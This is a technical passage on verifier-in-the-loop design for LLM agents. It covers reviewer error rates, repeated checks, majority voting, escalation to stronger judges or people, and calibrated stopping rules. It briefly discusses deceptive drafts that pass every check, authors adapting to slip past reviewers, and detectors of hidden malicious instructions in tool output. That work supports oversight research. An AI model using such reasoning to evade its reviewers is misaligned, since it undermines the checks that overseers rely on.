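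| Checks required | Precision | Drafts written | Checks made | Total cost, *L* = 100 | Total cost, *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.2% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 16.9 | 141.5 |
| 2 | 94.3% | 2.1 | 3.5 | 11.3 | 62.4 |
| 3 | 97.8% | 2.7 | 5.8 | **10.7** | 30.6 |
| 4 | 99.2% | 3.5 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 20.5 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 4.3 | 12.1 | 16.7 | **19.6** |

Making accepted defects ten times rarer takes about 1.7 times as many drafts with this reviewer. It would take twice as many with the strict reviewer (*f* = 0.05, *r* = 0.50), which rejects more correct work at every check. Without false rejects, the number of drafts would never exceed 1/*p*, however many checks the orchestrator required.

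The theorem matters most for long tasks in which each step builds on the last. If the author takes 20 such steps, the whole chain is correct 5% of the time with one check per step and 84% of the time with four.

A low-compute reviewer and a high-compute one can work better together than either does alone. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* gives an example with 1,020 steps, in which the author agent gets 5% of steps wrong. The low-compute check uses 0.2 times as much compute as an author call, passes 1% of wrong steps and refuses 5% of right ones. The high-compute check reviews a whole stretch of work without error and uses twice as much compute as an author call. If the work fails this check, the agent returns to the start of that stretch.

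Using only the perfect check, about every five steps, takes compute equal to 1.81 author calls per step. Using only the imperfect check, which needs less compute per run, twice per step takes 1.63 and leaves up to a 5% chance that the chain contains an error. Using the imperfect check once per step and the perfect check every 51 steps takes 1.41 and leaves no errors.

The study also tested occasional checking of GPT-6 Astra's work on chains of 16 arithmetic steps. A rule fixed beforehand set the interval between checks at four steps. This was the cheapest policy that met the target of at most 10% failures, and 1 chain in 100 failed. However, the checker was a program that could not make mistakes, which few agent loops have.

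### When reviewers make the same mistakes

All these gains depend on further reviews adding new evidence. Requiring two acceptances raises precision from 0.86 to 0.94 if the second review is independent, but leaves it at 0.86 if the second review always repeats the first. If the second review repeats the first in half of cases and is independent in the rest, precision rises to 0.90. A weaker second reviewer with *f* = 0.40 and *r* = 0.30 would raise precision to 0.92 if its errors were independent of the first reviewer's. Asking a weaker reviewer that works differently can therefore be better than asking the same one again.

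Some defective drafts may also pass a reviewer's check every time. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* extends its theorem to this case by giving each draft its own chance of passing a check. Suppose 5% of defective drafts always pass, the others pass 26% of the time, and correct drafts pass 80% of the time. The average false-accept rate is still about 30%.

Precision then peaks at 0.95 with three or four required acceptances. With ten, it falls to 0.83, below the 0.86 from a single review, because the deceptive drafts pass every extra review while more correct drafts are rejected by chance. Requiring unanimous acceptance can therefore reduce both the number of accepted drafts and the share of them that are correct.

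Majority voting has a similar weakness. Iyengar defines a draft's propensity as the probability that a randomly chosen call accepts it. As the number of calls grows, the majority accepts nearly every draft with a propensity above one half and rejects nearly every draft with a propensity below it. Voting removes the randomness of individual calls but amplifies any judgment that most of them share.

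Write *f*₁ and *r*₁ for the error rates of one call, and *f*ₖ and *r*ₖ for those of a majority of *k*. In a resampling loop with enough attempts, majority voting lowers precision exactly when

*f*ₖ/*f*₁ > (1 − *r*ₖ)/(1 − *r*₁).

Voting hurts when it raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones, so a rise in false accepts alone doesn't mean voting hurts.

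Iyengar illustrates this with an author who is right 40% of the time. Of the wrong answers, 60% have a 75% chance of passing any one reviewer call, and the rest have a 5% chance. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over many calls accepts 60%. If 90% of right answers always pass and 10% never do, the vote accepts the same right answers as a single call, so voting lowers precision from 0.56 to 0.50. If every right answer has a 60% chance of passing a single call, the vote accepts them all, and precision rises from 0.46 to 0.53 even though more wrong answers are accepted.

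To see which case applies to real judges, Iyengar used published verdicts by eight language models on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, drawing one judge at random for each call.

| | One call | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: wrong answers accepted | 50.7% | 53.4% |
| MATH-500: right answers accepted | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| MATH-500: average precision per question | 0.717 | 0.718 |
| GPQA: average precision per question | 0.569 | 0.638 |

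On MATH-500, nine calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of right answers by 2.6%, so the pooled data meet the condition for harm. Voting lowered precision on 61% of the questions, but average precision across questions barely changed. The share of correct final answers changed by at most 0.3 points, so most of the extra calls were wasted rather than harmful.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges shared fewer errors. With voting, they accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones. The share of correct final answers rose by 1.2 percentage points with 4 attempts per question, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64.

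Even on GPQA, voting was not always the best use of the budget. When a judge call used as much of the budget as writing an answer, always making nine calls scored 3.8 points below the best way to spend the budget, and always making one call scored 2.6 points below it. On MATH-500, the gaps were 1.7 points for nine calls and 0.1 points for one.

Forecasts of the benefit can also be too high if they use average error rates. Iyengar forecast a gain of 10 points with 64 attempts by assuming that the judges were equally reliable on every GPQA question. The real gain was about half that, because the judges' error rates varied with the difficulty of the question.

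If different models share this many errors, the eight votes that VRR-Stop takes from a single model probably share more. Running the code, or using another source of evidence that fails in different ways, may add more information than another review.

### Accepting, revising or escalating

The orchestrator can also hand the draft to someone who makes the final decision. Chow analysed this option in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify a case. If a wrong answer costs *L* and declining costs *h*, his rule accepts an answer when its probability of being correct is at least 1 − *h*/*L*. This is the same threshold as for handing refused drafts to a person.

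In an agent loop, revising is a third option. Let *h* again be the price of a person who always returns correct work. Measured against shipping correct work at no further cost, the expected losses are:

- accept: (1 − *b*)*L*;
- revise once and ship: *c* + *L*[*b*β + (1 − *b*)(1 − α)];
- escalate: *h*.

With the running values and *h* = 30, accepting loses 100(1 − *b*), revising loses 42 − 30*b* and escalating loses 30. The orchestrator should therefore escalate the worst drafts (*b* below 0.40), revise the middling ones (0.40 to 0.83) and accept the best (above 0.83).

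A refused draft from the 70% author has exactly a 0.40 probability of being correct, so revising and escalating are equally good. A refused draft from the 50% author has a 0.22 probability of being correct and should go to the person, because revising it would lose 35.3 units on average, 5.3 more than escalating.

The next table keeps *h* at 30 and varies the defect loss.

| Defect loss *L* | Escalate | Revise | Accept |
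|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Never | Below 0.80 | From 0.80 |
| 100 | Below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.83 | From 0.83 |
| 150 | Below 0.71 | 0.71 to 0.84 | From 0.84 |
| 200 | Below 0.85 | Never | From 0.85 |
| 1,000 | Below 0.97 | Never | From 0.97 |

Without escalation, making *L*, the loss from a defect, ten times as large barely moved the threshold, because the revised draft could be defective too. The person's work cannot be defective, so escalation becomes more attractive as *L* grows.

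Revision is no longer worthwhile once *c* + β*L* reaches (α + β)*h*, which happens here at a defect loss of 190. Above that loss, any draft good enough to risk revising is good enough to ship, and any worse draft should go to the person. By the same formula, when *L* = 100, revision is worth considering only if the person charges more than 17 units. If the person charges more than 42, escalation is never worthwhile.

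More reviews can reduce the need for escalation. Suppose *L* is 1,000 and the reviewer has accepted a draft from the 70% author. The belief is then 0.86, well below the threshold of 0.97, and escalating loses 30 units. One more acceptance would raise the belief only to 0.94, which still calls for escalation, but two more would raise it to 0.98, which is enough to ship. If each review adds 1 unit of loss, continuing until there are three acceptances in total or one refusal lowers the expected loss to 27.3. An orchestrator that considered only the next review would escalate immediately, because one more acceptance wouldn't be enough to ship the draft.

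### Sending uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge

Li and colleagues tested a version of this rule in which GPT-6 replaced JEV's low-confidence verdicts. On their timing sample, JEV costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6, and has a median time of 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89. The judge in these tests chooses the better of two answers, so its mistakes are wrong choices rather than false accepts or false rejects, but the decision to escalate is the same.

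Li and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.90 before testing it on 1,610 pairs. The combination sent 31% of the pairs to GPT-6 and chose correctly on 93.4% of all pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone. It cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 alone. The first two rows of the table show this result by benchmark. The last two come from a later test on new pairs, with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99.

| Pairs | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Combination | Sent to GPT-6 | Fee relative to GPT-6 |
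|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE, new (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, new (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

On RewardBench, JEV and GPT-6 together beat either one alone because they made different mistakes and JEV tended to have low confidence when it was wrong. The savings shrank where JEV was weak, since the orchestrator then had to pay for GPT-6 on most pairs. Escalating is right when the first reviewer is uncertain, but it makes the overall saving depend heavily on the mix of work.

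The stronger judge was useful when confidence was low. Li and colleagues compared the two models above and below a confidence of 0.90, using 4,850 judgments from three benchmarks. Above it, JEV was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6 94.4%, so escalating would not have improved accuracy. Below it, GPT-6 was right 75.0% of the time and JEV 67.7%. Based on their fees, each additional correct verdict cost roughly 15 cents, which is worth paying if a wrong verdict costs an hour of an engineer's time. For the same money, escalating uncertain items gave 90.2% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for escalating random ones.

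The first judge needs reliable confidence scores as well as a low price. Li and colleagues replaced JEV with other inexpensive models, choosing each threshold on the same small sample. Combining GPT-OSS 120B or Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-6 roughly matched GPT-6 alone on RewardBench, but lost 7.4 and 4.4 points, respectively, on JudgeBench because the thresholds accepted too many confident errors. The combination with GPT-4.1 mini lost less than a point, but it sent 92% of the JudgeBench pairs to GPT-6 and so saved almost nothing.

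When the worse answer had the more elaborate style, the combination scored a point below GPT-6 at a threshold of 0.90. Matching GPT-6 required a threshold of 0.99, which escalated 76% of these cases.

Escalation also delays the cases that need it. In a live run on 510 pairs, the median time fell from 2.10 seconds to 0.27, but an escalated pair took 2.50 seconds because it had to wait for both judges. The slowest 5% of cases took about as long as with GPT-6 alone.

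### When the final judge can be wrong

The three-way rule assumed that escalation always produces correct work. If a share *e* of the work is still defective after escalation, the price of escalating rises from *h* to *h* + *eL*. In the cases where revision has dropped out, the threshold for accepting a draft becomes

1 − *e* − *h*/*L*.

With *L* = 1,000 and *h* = 30, an error rate *e* of 5% lowers the threshold from 0.97 to 0.92. The threshold cannot exceed 1 − *e*, however much defects cost, because rejecting a draft is pointless when it is more likely to be correct than the result of escalating it. If *e* is above about 12%, the author's own revision is worth considering again for some drafts.

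The relevant *e* is the error rate on escalated work, which is usually harder than average. In the 4,850 judgments, GPT-6 was wrong on 10% of all items but on 25% of the items where JEV's confidence was low. Some of these errors are mistakes in the benchmarks' labels, especially on HaluEval, but the difference is still large enough to matter.

Errors that both judges make are the main limit on escalation. JEV made 75 mistakes on the 350 JudgeBench pairs, and GPT-6 made the same mistake on 15 of them (20%), compared with a 3% error rate on the pairs JEV judged correctly. No threshold can fix the shared errors, because both judges' verdicts are wrong.

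The combination also discards JEV's verdict whenever it escalates, although JEV was right on nine of GPT-6's 24 mistakes. Choosing the correct verdict whenever either judge gave it would have produced 95.7% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for GPT-6. Using Bayes' rule to combine the two verdicts according to their reliability could recover some of that difference, but Li and colleagues did not test such combinations. Their second judge did not see JEV's verdict, which at least avoided making its errors more dependent on JEV's.

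### When people have limited time

The rule can escalate more drafts than human reviewers have time to check. With *L* = 1,000 and *h* = 30, it would send every first draft from the 70% author to a person after one review, because even an acceptance leaves the belief at 0.86. If the person has time for only 200 of every 1,000 drafts, the orchestrator has to choose those where escalation saves the most.

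For a refused draft, the best alternative to escalating is revision, which loses 282 units, so escalating saves 252. For an accepted draft, it is shipping, which loses 138, so escalating saves only 108. All 200 places should therefore go to refused drafts. The orchestrator can apply the same logic by raising *h* in the formulas until the number of escalations fits the available time. The raised *h* includes the value of what the person could have done with another draft, as well as the original *h* for this one.

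More automated reviews also help when human reviewers are scarce. If the orchestrator ships a draft after three acceptances and escalates it at the first refusal, the person receives 63% of the drafts instead of all of them. If each automated review costs 1 unit and human review still costs 30, this saves less than 1 unit per draft. The benefit is much larger if the person can use the freed time to check work that nobody else can.

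A person should not always review the least reliable draft first. Suppose the belief that a draft is correct is 0.40 for a help page and 0.95 for a change to login code, and a defect would lose 50 units in the help page and 2,000 in the login code. Revising the help page loses 16 units on average, which is less than the person's charge. Shipping the login code loses 100 on average and revising it loses even more, so the person should review the login code.

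Sending people too much work can also make them less accurate. Suppose a defect would cause a loss of 1,000 units. If rushing raises a person's error rate from 2% to 10%, the total expected loss from escalating a draft rises from 50 units to 130. The threshold for shipping without human review then falls from 0.95 to 0.87.

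## Estimating error rates and setting a threshold under uncertainty

All these thresholds depend on rates that must be estimated, most directly with a labelled pilot. The designer runs the loop on a sample of real tasks, and a trusted judge, such as an expert or a much larger test suite, labels every draft correct or defective without access to the reviewer's verdict.

Suppose the pilot contains 200 drafts from the 70% author, 140 correct and 60 defective. If the reviewer refuses 28 of the correct drafts and accepts 18 of the defective ones, the estimates are *r* = 0.20 and *f* = 0.30. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 14% to 27% for *r* and from 20% to 43% for *f*.

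Estimating the repair rate α and the damage rate β requires labels before and after each revision. In this pilot, the reviewer sends back 42 defective drafts and 28 correct ones. If revision fixes 25 of the defective drafts and breaks 3 of the correct ones, α is about 0.60 and β about 0.11. With only 28 correct drafts, β could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.27. If α is 0.60 and *c*/*L* is 0.02, the break-even belief falls from 0.91 to 0.67 as β rises across that range.

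### Known-correct work and planted defects

A designer can create more examples of the rare cases. To measure *r*, the designer gives the reviewer work already known to be correct and counts the refusals. To measure β, the designer returns such work to the author with a false objection, as Bui did, and counts how often the author breaks it. The designer can also plant a defect in correct work to test whether the reviewer notices it and whether the author can repair it.

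Artificial examples can give misleading error rates if they don't look like the author's real work. Li (2026), in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, tested JEV and a second fast model, LAYA, on small decisions that agent systems make, such as whether a text contains a hidden malicious instruction. Li first pasted short user queries into the output of tools such as an email reader. A large language model used for comparison raised false alarms on 3.3% of the harmless texts when they came from a user, but on 25% when they appeared as tool output. It raised none in either position when the texts were passages typical of tool output, which showed that the earlier false alarms came from the odd placement of the user queries.

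Planted faults can also be too easy to find. LAYA missed at most 29% of attacks presented on their own, but missed about half of those embedded in a longer passage.

Making the tests harder also creates a risk that a planted fault is not actually a fault. When Li replaced random wrong tools with ones similar to the right tool, JEV's accuracy at choosing a tool fell to 84.5%. An audit by a language model then found that another tool would also have worked in 19.8% of the cases. Where only one tool was valid, JEV was right 98.9% of the time.

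Labelling mistakes distort the measured *f* most when defects are rare. Of 1,000 drafts from the 95% author, 50 are defective, and the running reviewer accepts 15 of them. If the judge wrongly labels 2% of the correct drafts as defective, the defective group gains 19 drafts, of which the reviewer will accept about 15. The measured *f* is then 44% instead of 30%.

### What refused work hides

Production logs contain users' reports of faults in shipped work. These reports can serve as labels without extra annotation, but only for work the reviewer accepted. The author revises or discards refused work, so nobody finds out whether it was correct. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

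Suppose a log shows that a reviewer accepted 650 of 1,000 drafts, and that 90 of those accepted were later found defective. This log is consistent with very different error rates, depending on how many of the 350 rejected drafts were correct.

| Refused drafts that were correct | *p* | *f* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 20% | 0% |
| 140 | 70% | 30% | 20% |
| 300 | 86% | 64% | 35% |

A small audit of refused work removes most of this uncertainty. If a judge examines 50 randomly chosen refused drafts and finds 20 correct, the 95% interval for the number of correct drafts among all 350 is 97 to 188. That puts *f* between 26% and 36%, and *r* between 15% and 25%. These ranges assume that users found every defect in the accepted work. In a repair loop, the judge must examine the version that the reviewer refused, because a correct final version could have started as either a defective draft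 or a correct one.

The audit can sample refused drafts at a higher rate than accepted ones, as long as the estimates correct for the difference. If the judge examines 2% of accepted drafts and 20% of refused ones, each audited accepted draft counts 50 times and each audited refused draft counts 5 times.

### How many labels a claim needs

Suppose a pilot contains 59 defective drafts and the reviewer refuses all of them. If the false-accept rate *f* were 5%, the chance of this result would be 0.95^59, or 4.8%, and a higher *f* would make it less likely. The designer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that *f* is at most 5%. To claim a limit of 1% with the same confidence, the designer would need 299 defective drafts without a false accept.

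Collecting 59 defective drafts takes about 200 drafts from the 70% author and nearly 1,200 from the 95% author, so measuring *f* takes more drafts as authors improve. The calculation also assumes that the defective drafts are a random sample of the author's real defects. A pilot with 59 variations on one bug provides little evidence about other bugs.

The right decision can be clear even when the intervals are wide. In the 200-draft pilot, the unfavourable ends of the intervals are *f* = 0.43 and *r* = 0.27. At those rates, the belief is 0.53 after a refusal and 0.80 after an acceptance. When the orchestrator can revise once and then ship, the threshold is 0.83, so it should still revise refused drafts. Shipping accepted drafts might be wrong, but revising them would gain only about 2 units each.

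The same was true when Wu and colleagues tested VRR-Stop on calls to software functions. The reviewer's *J* was just 0.07, but the rule with estimated rates finished within 0.3 points of the rule with true rates. The estimation errors did not matter because the drafts were far enough from the boundary, unlike in the Llama case.

Iyengar proves a similar result for SPLIT. The loss from choosing the wrong settings is at most the difference between SPLIT's prediction errors for the chosen and best settings, so an error common to all settings cancels out. In a simulation on MATH problems, the largest prediction error averaged 11.1 percentage points, but SPLIT's choices were on average 0.54 points worse than the best available.

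### Why measured rates go stale

Even an accurate estimate of *f* may not apply to the next author. Iyengar used a larger test suite to identify wrong programs, then measured what share of them passed the original HumanEval tests. The share was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, it tended to be higher for more accurate authors, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

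Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce false positives at higher rates. This is compatible with Iyengar's result because they measure the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, whereas Iyengar measures the share of *wrong* programs that pass (*f*). Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a weak author is right 10% of the time and *f* = 1.5%, then 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong author is right 87% of the time and *f* = 31%, only 4% are wrong. Tests can therefore miss a larger share of the strong author's errors even though its accepted programs are more often correct.

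An orchestrator that keeps the old *f* after an upgrade will underestimate the risk. With *f* = 0.30, it would expect 1.9% of the 95% author's accepted drafts to be defective. If the new author's mistakes are subtler and *f* is really 0.60, the actual share is 3.8%.

For reviewers that return scores, a new cut-off can correct this. Iyengar compared two Llama models as authors, using 19 reward models as reviewers. With a fixed cut-off, the stronger author's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the reviewers. After Iyengar adjusted the cut-off for each author so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the stronger author's wrong answers passed more often under only 9, about as many as chance would produce. The stronger author had received higher scores for both right and wrong answers. Pass-or-fail tests have no cut-off to adjust, so the designer has to add tests or accept the higher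 *f*.

Changes to the reviewer can also change its error rates. Li found that rewording the instructions and drawing a new sample of cases moved the accuracy of both fast models by 5 to 15 points on each kind of decision. A pilot therefore measures error rates for one combination of author, reviewer, prompt and task mix, and changing any of them is a reason to label a new sample.

Thresholds can also adjust themselves during use. In tests on simulated engine data whose pattern shifted, Wang found that the best self-adjusting threshold reduced the average loss per reading, measured against the best choice in hindsight, from 0.42 to 0.16. Selective labels affect this method too, because the threshold changes only after a call to the large model, and readings that trigger no call provide no feedback.

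### Pooling easy and hard tasks

Average error rates may not describe any actual task. The table splits the 70% author's work into easy and hard tasks, and the reviewer is more lenient on the easy ones.

| | Share of tasks | Drafts correct | *f* | *r* | Belief after acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 60% | 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.97 |
| Hard tasks | 40% | 32.5% | 27% | 50% | 0.47 |
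| All tasks | 100% | 70% | 30% | 20% | 0.86 |

The overall *f* mostly reflects hard tasks, which produce 90% of the defective drafts, while the overall *r* mostly reflects easy tasks, which produce 81% of the correct ones. An orchestrator that uses the bottom row will ship every accepted draft, even on hard tasks, where an accepted draft is more likely to be defective than correct. At the running repair and damage rates, revising an accepted draft on a hard task would gain about 25 units.

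In the software-patch experiment, SPLIT fell 2.36 points short of the best choice in hindsight when it used pooled rates, but only 0.33 points short when it used rates that varied by issue. Letting the rates vary also roughly halved its forecast error, from 5.35 to 2.74 points.

Estimating separate rates requires more labels, and Iyengar found that neither approach was best on every dataset. One version of SPLIT fits both models to half of each task's pilot samples, then keeps the one that better predicts the result on the full pilot. This version's gap in the patch experiment was 0.56 points, so it is a reasonable default when nobody knows how much the reviewer's errors depend on the task.

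### Testing a cut-off on new data

A cut-off can look better than it is if the designer tests it on the data used to choose it. Suppose the designer labels 100 defective drafts and picks the lowest cut-off that at most five of them pass. The designer chose the cut-off to keep the measured *f* on those drafts at or below 5%, so that figure is weak evidence of how often new defective drafts will pass.

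Li measured this problem for fast models used as gates, which decide whether a more expensive step should run. The goal was to miss at most 5% of the cases that needed the expensive step. Li chose the cut-off on a random half of the data, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 500 times. The median miss rate was close to 5%, but about half of the splits exceeded the target. In the worst 5% of splits, the miss rate was at least 6% to 8% for decisions with 800 cases that needed the expensive step, and at least 10% to 17% for decisions with 100 to 200 such cases.

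The designer can allow for this by choosing a stricter cut-off. The table gives the largest number of labelled defective drafts that may pass if the designer wants 95% confidence that *f* is at most 5%.

| Defective drafts labelled | Most that may pass | Share passing in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0% |
| 93 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 200 | 4 | 2.0% |
| 800 | 29 | 3.6% |

With 200 defective drafts, for example, the designer should set the cut-off just above the fifth-highest score among them. This rule is valid even though the same drafts determine the cut-off, if they are a random sample and nobody used them to tune the reviewer. A designer who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the best result needs new data to estimate its true error rate.

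### A guarantee when the author adapts to the reviewer

An *f* measured on first drafts can be too low for the later rounds of a repair loop, when more of the remaining defects are ones the reviewer can't see. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) gives a stopping rule that allows for this. The rule keeps the expected share of accepted proposals that are wrong below a chosen limit, however the proposals' author uses the reviewer's earlier feedback.

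The rule measures evidence with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 when the draft is defective. It works like the payout on a one-unit bet that the draft is correct, at odds that give no expected profit if the draft is defective. A defective draft gets an e-value of 20 or more at most one time in 20, since otherwise the average would exceed 1, so a large e-value is strong evidence that the draft is correct.

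If the error rates of the reviewer in the running example are known, the factors by which its verdicts multiply the odds are e-values. For a defective draft, the average multiplier is 0.3 × 2.67 + 0.7 × 0.29, or 1. If the designer estimates *f* as 0.20 instead of 0.30, the multipliers become 4 and 0.25, and their true average for a defective draft is 1.38. Because this average exceeds 1, the multipliers are no longer e-values and the guarantee fails.

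Hegazy and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the new draft with defective drafts that past runs produced in the same round. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Label every draft in a set of past runs, including the drafts that the loop would have refused.
2. In each round, mix the new draft's recent reviewer scores with those of the past defective drafts from that round.
3. Estimate how much more typical each set of scores is of correct work than of defective work, and divide a one-unit bet among the drafts in proportion.
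4. Multiply the stake on the new draft by the number of drafts in the mix. The result is its e-value.
5. Accept the new draft if its e-value reaches a bar that depends on the error limit and the number of rounds.

If the new draft is defective, it does not differ systematically from the others, so its average stake is at most an equal share and its average e-value is at most 1. This holds even if the estimates in step 3 are poor, which only makes correct drafts harder to recognise. Because late drafts are compared with late defective drafts, the comparison already accounts for what the author has learned about getting past the reviewer.

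Suppose the estimated likelihood ratios of 99 past defective drafts add up to 99, and the new draft's ratio is 50. The new draft's stake is 50/149, so its e-value is 100 × 50/149, or about 34. If the loop splits a 10% error limit equally across ten rounds, a single draft needs an e-value of at least 10/0.10, or 100, to be accepted. The loop would refuse this draft because 34 is below 100.

That bar is often stricter than it needs to be, so Hegazy and colleagues use a second set of labelled runs to lower it. They replay those runs with a range of bars and record the share of wrong acceptances. This share can rise or fall as the bar drops, because a lower bar admits correct drafts as well as defective ones. Standard calibration methods can't handle this. Their method accepts a setting only if it would stay within the limit whatever errors the next run might produce. If no setting qualifies,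 it accepts nothing. If calibration showed that the bar in the example could be four times lower, it would fall to 25 and the draft would pass.

The guarantee assumes that the new run comes from the same source as the labelled ones, with the same author, reviewer and mix of tasks. The author may adapt within a run, but the guarantee no longer holds if someone replaces the author with a newer model. The two sets of labelled runs must also be separate. With a 5% limit, the calibration set needs at least 19 runs, even if none contains an error.

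The limit also covers all runs, counting those that accept nothing as having no errors. When the loop stops at its first acceptance, a 10% limit means that, on average, at most 10% of runs end in a wrong acceptance. If only half of the runs accept anything, up to 20% of the accepted drafts could be wrong.

Hegazy and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation where high reviewer scores gradually became a sign of wrong answers over 50 rounds. With a 10% error limit, the average error was 8.2%. A simpler calibration method reached 8.5%, so the new method had no advantage at that limit, but it used more of the allowed error at higher limits.

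They then applied it to protein design, where two generative models, RFdiffusion and Proteina, designed structures around a fixed functional segment over 30 rounds. In each round, a fast reviewer scored eight candidate structures by predicting amino-acid sequences for them and checking whether those sequences would fold into the intended shape. Half of the next round's candidates continued from the best-scoring one. They later used AlphaFold 3, a slower structure predictor, to determine which winning designs counted as correct.

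Hegazy and colleagues generated 300 runs with each model. They tested the rule on one run at a time, using 199 of the others to compute e-values and the remaining 100 to calibrate the threshold. As they raised the error limit from 5% to 20%, the rule returned more designs and a larger share of them were wrong. Asking for up to five or ten designs instead of one also produced more designs, without substantially increasing the error rate.

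The experiment shows that the rule can return useful designs while the generator searches for high scores. The 300 runs were variations on only ten design tasks, so the experiment is a fairly easy test of the assumption that new runs resemble old ones. A design counted as correct if AlphaFold 3 agreed with it, which is weaker evidence than making the protein.

The main obstacle in a coding loop is labelling. A 30-round loop with 299 labelled runs requires almost 9,000 judgements, most of which may be of drafts that would never ship. The method suits settings like protein design, where a compute-intensive program can supply the labels. If people have to judge every draft, a short loop with an audited cut-off is more realistic.

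### When the costs are uncertain

Costs are often harder to estimate than error rates, but a rough figure may be enough. Suppose the designer puts the defect loss *L* at 100 but could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. In the repair loop with one revision, the threshold is 0.77 if *L* is 33, 0.83 if it is 100, and 0.85 if it is 300. At all three values, the orchestrator should ship the 70% author's accepted drafts (belief 0.86) and revise the refused ones (0.40).

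The decision is less robust if the orchestrator can escalate to a person who charges 30 and always returns correct work. The table shows the expected loss for one accepted draft.

| True defect loss *L* | Ship | Escalate | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 4.6 | 30 | Ship |
| 100 | 13.8 | 30 | Ship |
| 300 | 41.5 | 30 | Escalate |

The best choice changes when *L* reaches 30/0.138, or about 217, so the designer only needs to judge whether a defect costs more or less than that. Calculating this switching point is a simple form of sensitivity analysis, and it shows whether refining the cost estimate is worthwhile.

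The same analysis applies to the number of attempts in a resampling loop. In the two-type model that Stroebl and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, a passing program is correct 84% of the time on the first attempt and 58% on the second. One attempt is best if the loss from a wrong program is about 1.4 to 5 times the gain from a correct one. A threefold error in the penalty might therefore leave the best number of attempts unchanged or reduce it to zero.

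If *L* remains uncertain, the designer can use its average. Expected losses rise in proportion to *L*, so the spread around the average doesn't affect the choice. Rare large losses still matter because they raise the average. If a defect causes a loss of 100 nine times out of ten and 1,500 otherwise, the average is 240, and the orchestrator should escalate even though a loss of 100 alone would not justify it.

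Without probabilities, the designer can prepare for the worst case by minimising either the maximum loss or the maximum regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best choice in hindsight. Escalating has the smaller maximum loss, 30 units against 41.5 for shipping. Shipping has the smaller maximum regret, 11.5 units against 25.4 for escalating. Minimising the maximum loss makes sense when a large loss could be ruinous, as with a security breach, while minimising the maximum regret suits a loop that handles many small tasks.

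Some cost estimates are wrong because they leave out an item. Li tested JEV as a first screen for harmful requests, with a large language model reviewing whatever it flagged. The first analysis found a 23.9% saving but omitted the cost of running JEV. Including that cost reduced the saving to 4.3%, and with a more cautious cut-off, the two models together cost 4.7% more than the large one alone. If the round cost *c* omits the reviewer's calls or the time people spend handling failures, extra rounds will look better than they are.

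When nobody can estimate the cost of a defect, the designer can follow Neyman and Pearson and cap *f*. The cap should apply to the upper end of the confidence interval for *f*, and the designer should calculate what share of accepted drafts could be defective under it. Suppose the 200-draft pilot supports an *f* of at most 5% for a strict reviewer that refuses about half of the correct drafts. At the unfavourable ends of the intervals for *p* and *r*, up to 6.5% of accepted drafts would be defective. If a person could fix any draft for 30 units, shipping at that defect rate makes sense only if a defect costs less than about 460 units. A designer who cannot estimate the cost of a security hole may still be able to judge whether it exceeds 460 units.
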